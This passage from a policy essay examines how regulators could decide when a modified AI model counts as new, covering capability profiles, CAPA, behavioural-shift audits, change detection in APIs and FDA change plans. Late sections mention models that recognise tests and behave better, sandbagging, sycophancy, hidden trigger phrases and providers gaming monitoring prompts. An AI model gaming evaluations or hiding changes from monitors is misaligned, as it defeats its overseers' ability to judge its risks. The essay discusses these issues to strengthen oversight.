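Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility by running the same tests on the original and modified models. If only the modified model produced the harmful output, the modifier would be responsible. If the original produced it too, the original provider would generally be responsible, though both companies could be liable if the modification had made an existing fault worse. The comparison requires a copy of the original. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but a model behind an API may become unavailable when its developer replaces it, so they propose a voluntary repository of reference versions.

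Liability only helps after someone has suffered harm and traced it to the model. Documentation would make the harm easier to trace, since a victim who doesn't know that a company fine-tuned the model has no reason to compare it with the original version.

### How many modifiers would a stricter test cover?

No reliable count of modifiers seems to exist. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than a million models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. That count is almost two years old, and it covers models, not companies. One person may have uploaded dozens, and some models may have no users. Williams and colleagues say only that modifiers appear to number in the thousands.

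The count still gives a rough idea of the burden. If each of the 80,000 Llama versions needed a full assessment that took one person 20 working days, the total would be 1.6 million days, or about 7,300 person-years at 220 working days a year. If each needed only a short form that took an hour, the total would be about 45 person-years, spread over everyone who had modified a model.

The harm from modified models is harder to estimate. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm. They suggest this may be because it is difficult to prove that a modification was the cause, and because reporters rarely check whether someone modified the model. The small number of cases is a good reason not to require 80,000 full assessments, but it is weak evidence that small modifications are safe.

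A short registration form would be easier to justify. Williams and colleagues point out that light duties such as registration would help regulators understand who modifies models and what risks they create. The form could record the original model, the training data and any safety tests the modifier repeated. People who had removed safeguards on purpose probably wouldn't fill it in, but many businesses would, including some that had unknowingly weakened their model's refusals.

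## Could a test based on behaviour work better?

Training compute is easy to count but is weak evidence of how a modification changed a model. An alternative is to test the model before and after the modification. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside researchers to work out how. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a regulator either measure the change in behaviour directly or estimate it from facts about the modification, such as how much data it used.

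### Comparing capability profiles

The direct method they favour gives each version of a model a capability profile made up of scores for four broad abilities: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

A companion study from the Joint Research Centre explains the scoring. An AI model rates test tasks by how much of each ability they demand. The tester then runs the model being tested on those tasks, and its score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model might fail a maths problem because the wording is difficult, so the tester leaves out tasks that demand more of another ability than the level under test. The suggested collection has more than 16,000 tasks.

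The difference between two versions is the sum of the differences in their scores:

D = |new₁ − old₁| + |new₂ − old₂| + |new₃ − old₃| + |new₄ − old₄|

Here old₁ is the original model's score for the first ability, new₁ is the modified model's score for the same ability, and so on. The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because small changes add up. Suppose one update raises a model's reasoning score by 0.6 and the next raises its comprehension score by 0.6. The sum is 1.2, but the largest single difference is 0.6. With a threshold of 1, the two updates together would count as producing a new model only if the sum were used. Using the sum would help with the problem of companies splitting one large modification into several small ones, which the one-third test doesn't clearly address.

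### Comparing individual answers

Two models can have the same scores and still answer many questions differently. The second direct measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), detects this. It comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, who wanted to know whether AI models that supervise each other make the same mistakes. The tester gives both versions the same multiple-choice questions and records the probability each one assigns to each option. Then:

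CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement. For each question, the tester multiplies the two versions' probabilities for each option and adds up the results, then averages these totals over all questions:

A = average of [p₁(a) × p₂(a) + p₁(b) × p₂(b) + …]

p₁(a) is the probability that the original model gives to option a, and p₂(a) is the modified model's probability for the same option.

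E is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are right equally often:

E = r₁ × r₂ + (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × m

r₁ and r₂ are the average probabilities that the two versions give to the correct option. m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1), so it is 1/3 if every question has four options. The first part of the formula covers agreement on correct answers, and the second covers agreement on wrong ones.

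A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative figure means less.

An invented test of one ability has 100 four-option questions, ten at each of ten difficulty levels. The original model correctly answers every question up to level 4, half the questions at level 5 and none above that. This gives it a score of 5 and a total of 45 correct answers. For simplicity, each version of the model puts all its probability on one option per question.

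After a first update, the model gets the other five questions right at level 5 and picks different wrong answers at every higher level. Its score is still 5, but the versions agree only on the 40 easiest questions:

A = 0.40

E = 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 × 1/3 ≈ 0.30

CAPA ≈ (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14

A different update leaves 90 answers unchanged but corrects the five wrong answers at level 5 and five more at level 6. The score rises to 6, while CAPA stays fairly high.

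| Version | Score | Distance from original | CAPA with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first update | 5 | 0 | 0.14 |
| After the other update | 6 | 1 | 0.85 |

A company whose product relied on particular answers would care about the first update, while a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would care more about the other.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating a model as new if its CAPA falls below a fixed threshold. This would work badly for models that are often unsure. Suppose a model always gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the other three. Its CAPA against an identical copy of itself is 0, because A and E are both 0.52. A regulator would have to measure the original model's CAPA against itself and compare each result with that value.

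### Capability is only part of behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider capability profiles the more suitable of the two measures, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. A narrow set wouldn't represent the model's overall behaviour, and a set broad enough to do so would be impractical.

They don't propose a threshold for either measure because they regard the choice as mainly one of policy, and because they lacked data on how many modified models each threshold would classify as new. Those are fair reasons for researchers to stop there, but a regulator still lacks the number that would decide most cases.

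More seriously, capability profiles don't cover propensities. June's fine-tuning made the model refuse fewer dangerous chemistry requests but left its knowledge and reasoning unchanged, so the capability distance would be about zero. It would probably also have been small for the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it to future work. Without one, their preferred test would miss many of the changes that cheap fine-tuning causes most easily.

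Some of the same researchers have since started on that work. Propensities are harder to score than capabilities because more isn't always better. For example, an adviser who takes every risk or none at all does badly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) therefore gives each test question a range of propensity within which a model should succeed. In one example, a model has to choose the pot with more money. Even a slight preference for red can lead it to the wrong choice if the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, but only a strong preference will if the blue pot holds $200. The pattern of mistakes over about 250 questions shows how strong the preference is.

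The researchers tested twelve models on four propensities, including risk aversion, on a scale from roughly −3 to +3. Without special instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, meaning it was very willing to take risks, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.78. When the researchers used system prompts to push models in either direction, the scores usually moved as expected. The method can therefore detect some changes that involve no training compute.

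*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities and 8,376 questions. One AI model wrote the questions, each with an intended range, and another assigned its own range without seeing the first. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This agreement is good enough for research, but a company could reasonably object if a legal duty depended on a difference of one level. Most of the 28 propensities, such as altruism and need for power, come from human psychology, and none directly measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

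### Estimating the change from the modification

Testing every modified model takes work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies: the cost of the modification, the compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration. For fine-tuning, strength could mean how many parameters changed and by how much.

Most of these proxies fail to detect quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. It involves no training and no data, and Pacchiardi and colleagues mark cost and compute as not applicable either. Only a measure of strength, such as the number of bits left for each weight, detects the change. The effect on behaviour may often be small. In a pilot with small text classifiers, the tool described in *Alteron* (2026) flagged 16 regressions across three successive updates, and only one of the regressions came after quantisation. But very coarse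 quantisation could damage a model badly, and a compute test would not detect it.

A proxy is useful only if it predicts the change in behaviour, so Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an experiment to check this for each common method of modification:

1. Choose the measures that describe the modification, such as the number of bits per weight.
2. Apply the modification to several models at different strengths, for example by quantising GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits.
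3. Measure the capability distance between each original and its modified versions.
4. If the chosen measures predict the distance well, convert the threshold for capability distance into a threshold for the proxy.

They expect the answer to depend on the method, since some kinds of fine-tuning achieve more with the same compute. It should also depend on the direction of the change, because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one.

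The one-third test is a proxy of this kind, and the Commission adopted it without publishing such an experiment. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the research programme that produced this study also informed the Commission's guidelines. Fine-tuning results so far suggest that compute would do poorly in step 4, at least for propensities, because datasets of the same size had very different effects depending on their content. The three suggested models are small and old, so a threshold based on them might not hold for current systemic-risk models.

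### Tests that compare two versions

Other researchers have built tools that look for differences between versions without producing a full profile. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool closest to what a regulator would need. The tester chooses a behaviour, such as toxic language, and a program that scores answers for it between 0 and 1. Both versions answer the same prompts.

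The test then works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, and a small neural network uses the scores so far to bet on how the two versions' next scores will differ. Successful bets multiply the stake. If the versions behave alike, no strategy can make the stake grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore reports a change when the stake reaches 20. The tester can check the stake after every batch and stop early, so large differences take fewer prompts to detect. The tester can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores small differences.

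Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each during the process. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least-changed versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it gave false alarms in fewer than 5% of comparisons between identical models. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 on groups of ordinary tasks. The most toxic of these versions, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and rewrite sentences, was more toxic than a version trained to refuse less, although a company that judged the risk by the purpose of the training would probably have expected the opposite.

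This test finds only changes in behaviours that the tester thought to score. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for other changes. Both versions answer prompts on many subjects, and an AI model typically sees 20 pairs of answers on one subject. It then proposes a description of how the versions differ, for example that one gives more cautious advice. A second AI model gets that description and new answers, without knowing which version wrote them, and tries to tell the versions apart. The method keeps a description only if it works on these new answers, and it limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

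Pope and colleagues checked the method by secretly giving one copy of a model a personality. They tried 36 personalities, with four runs for each, and the method identified the personality in every run, including from prompts on unrelated subjects. They then compared an ordinary Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, and the method confirmed a difference on about 108 of 135 subjects. After a much narrower change, editing facts that a model had learned, it confirmed a difference on about 41 of the same subjects.

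A third group of tools only detects that something has changed, but costs very little to run. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends a model the letter "x" and records the probabilities for the first token of its reply. Many APIs don't reveal these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so the model starts giving the same token every time.

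The table shows how well these methods distinguished changed models from unchanged ones. AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
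| Near-tied prompts, five prompts with three samples each | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The second row comes from the 2026 study, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.

Both of the cheap methods could often detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, so they are far too sensitive for deciding when a developer needs new documentation. They also can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Developers already know when they have changed their own models, so the methods are more useful to outsiders. In 2025, log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes among 189 commercial services in just over four months. Of the providers the researchers asked about earlier changes, two declined to share details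 and two didn't reply. The 2026 study followed 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, one of which matched a model replacement in the provider's public changelog. The AI Office could use such a monitor to find updates it hadn't been told about, then ask the developer what had changed.

### Noise, prompts and models that recognise tests

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a test needs enough prompts to separate a real change from chance. For a refusal rate, a standard approximation gives the number of prompts per version:

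n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The figure of 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. June's fall from 97% to 80% would take only about 50 prompts to detect. A fall from 97% to 95% would take about 1,500. The threshold for a material change therefore largely determines what the test costs.

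Checking more behaviours also produces more false alarms. A developer that checks 50 behaviours, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect two or three alarms after an update that changed nothing. Stricter limits for each behaviour solve this but require more prompts. The capability distance ignores the direction of each difference, so random errors in the four scores never cancel out. Two tests of the same model will therefore almost always give a distance above zero, and any threshold has to allow for that.

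Even a large set of prompts can miss differences between two versions if it doesn't include the right ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares ways of describing such differences, using real conversations with chatbots. It warns that these prompts may miss differences in specialised fields and that its framework can't measure how many real differences went undetected. A developer that chose its own prompts could, deliberately or not, choose ones on which the versions agree. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test can't reliably find highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave.

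Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with real users. If both versions do this equally, a comparison may show no difference even though one behaves worse in ordinary use. If an update makes the model better at recognising tests, its results may improve while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same or gets worse. A developer can reduce the problem by drawing prompts from real conversations and by monitoring the new version after release, but neither step removes it. Scoring some of the behaviours that matter most here, such as deception and deliberate underperformance, is an open problem according to Richter and colleagues.

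A provider could cheat in a similar way. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the provider could identify an outsider's monitoring prompts and keep answering those consistently after changing the model. A regulator would need to vary its prompts and send them from accounts that look like ordinary customers.

### Two regimes that already judge changes this way

The AI Act judges changes by their effect, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. According to one of the Act's recitals, the changed system should then be treated as new and assessed again. The amount of compute is irrelevant,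 so a one-line change that made the software reject older applicants could qualify even if a large retraining didn't.

Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices that contain AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its application. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.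 If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

For example, the plan for software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 92% of cases in a fixed set of 2,000 images and doesn't produce more false alarms. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go to hospitals. A version that also looks for lung cancer needs a new submission because the plan doesn't cover that use.

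Neither regime carries over directly to general-purpose models. Both depend on an intended purpose, which tells the assessor what to test and how good the result has to be. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has none. An update could make such a model better at writing poems and worse at answering medical questions, and no stated purpose would settle whether the change mattered. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also finds the intended purpose harder to discern for general-purpose and agentic systems. General-purpose models also undergo no conformity assessment, so there is no original plan to judge a change against.

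Advance planning may also be hard to borrow. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that would let a provider calculate, before release, how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change its model, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

The FDA's approach doesn't require such a prediction. The manufacturer promises to test each new version and release it only if it meets limits that the FDA has already seen. An AI developer could make the same promise for a list of serious risks, for example that each new version will refuse more than 95% of dangerous chemistry requests. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already do part of this, because their Model Reports state conditions under which the case for accepting a risk would no longer hold. But unlike the FDA, the AI Office doesn't approve those conditions in advance.

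### A cheap test for every update

These methods could work together in two stages. The developer would run a short, fixed set of tests on every update and publish the results with the version number. It would carry out a full assessment and write new documentation only if the tests showed a material change. Richter and colleagues suggest using their test this way, as a screen to better target full evaluations. METR's template for developers and the Code of Practice already combine light tests with fuller ones, but both let the developer choose most of the tests, and the Code also lets it choose when to run them.

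The first stage could have three parts:

- tests of conduct, such as refusals, deception and flattery, with enough prompts to detect a change of a few percentage points
- short tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking
- an open-ended comparison like Pope and colleagues', to find changes that nobody had thought to test for

Like Google, the developer would compare each update with the last version that went through a full assessment, to catch small declines that add up over several updates. It would also have to test the model with the system prompt and tools that customers will get, because a test of the model alone would miss September's browser and terminal.

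An invented example gives an idea of the savings. Suppose a developer releases 20 updates a year, four of which change the model materially. A full assessment takes 20 working days and the short tests take half a day. With detection and false-alarm rates of 80% and 5%, close to those that Richter and colleagues found, the totals are:

| | Full assessment of every update | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
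| Short tests | None | 20 × 0.5 = 10 days |
| Full assessments of material changes | 4 × 20 = 80 days | 3.2 × 20 = 64 days |
| Full assessments of other updates | 16 × 20 = 320 days | 0.8 × 20 = 16 days |
| Total | 400 days | 90 days |
| Material changes missed at the first stage | None | 0.8 a year |

Two stages would save more than three quarters of the work, but the developer would miss almost one material change a year. More prompts would reduce that number. At $12 per million output tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, a thousand answers of 500 tokens cost $6. Most of the expense would be paying people to write good tests and look into alarms. The real detection rate could be much lower than 80%, because Richter and colleagues tested small models for toxicity, which is easier to score than deception in a large model.

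Developers would also learn to pass the tests. If the same 1,000 prompts decided every case, a developer could keep adjusting its model until it gave the right results on those prompts, without improving its behaviour elsewhere. The AI Office or an independent evaluator could keep some of the prompts secret and replace them regularly. Both the old and new versions would then have to answer the new prompts, so the developer would need to keep the old version available.

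A test based on behaviour would still need a definition of material change. A two-point fall in the refusal rate might be trivial for a model that knows little chemistry but serious for one that could help an expert. Separate limits for each risk would therefore make more sense than a single limit on overall behavioural change. The developer could propose these limits in its Model Report or framework before it knew how the next update would perform, which would make it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result as immaterial.

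This design suits a developer that already has duties and needs to know when to redo its documentation. It works less well for deciding who must document a changed model, because a company that modified someone else's model would learn its duties only after training it and would need access to the original for comparison. The Commission could keep the one-third test as an early warning for very large modifications and ask companies making smaller ones to run the short tests before release. A material increase in risk would then count as evidence of the "significant change" that the guidelines already require. A business that had accidentally weakened its model's refusals would find out in time to repair them, but the authorities would still have to look for models whose refusals someone had removed on purpose.
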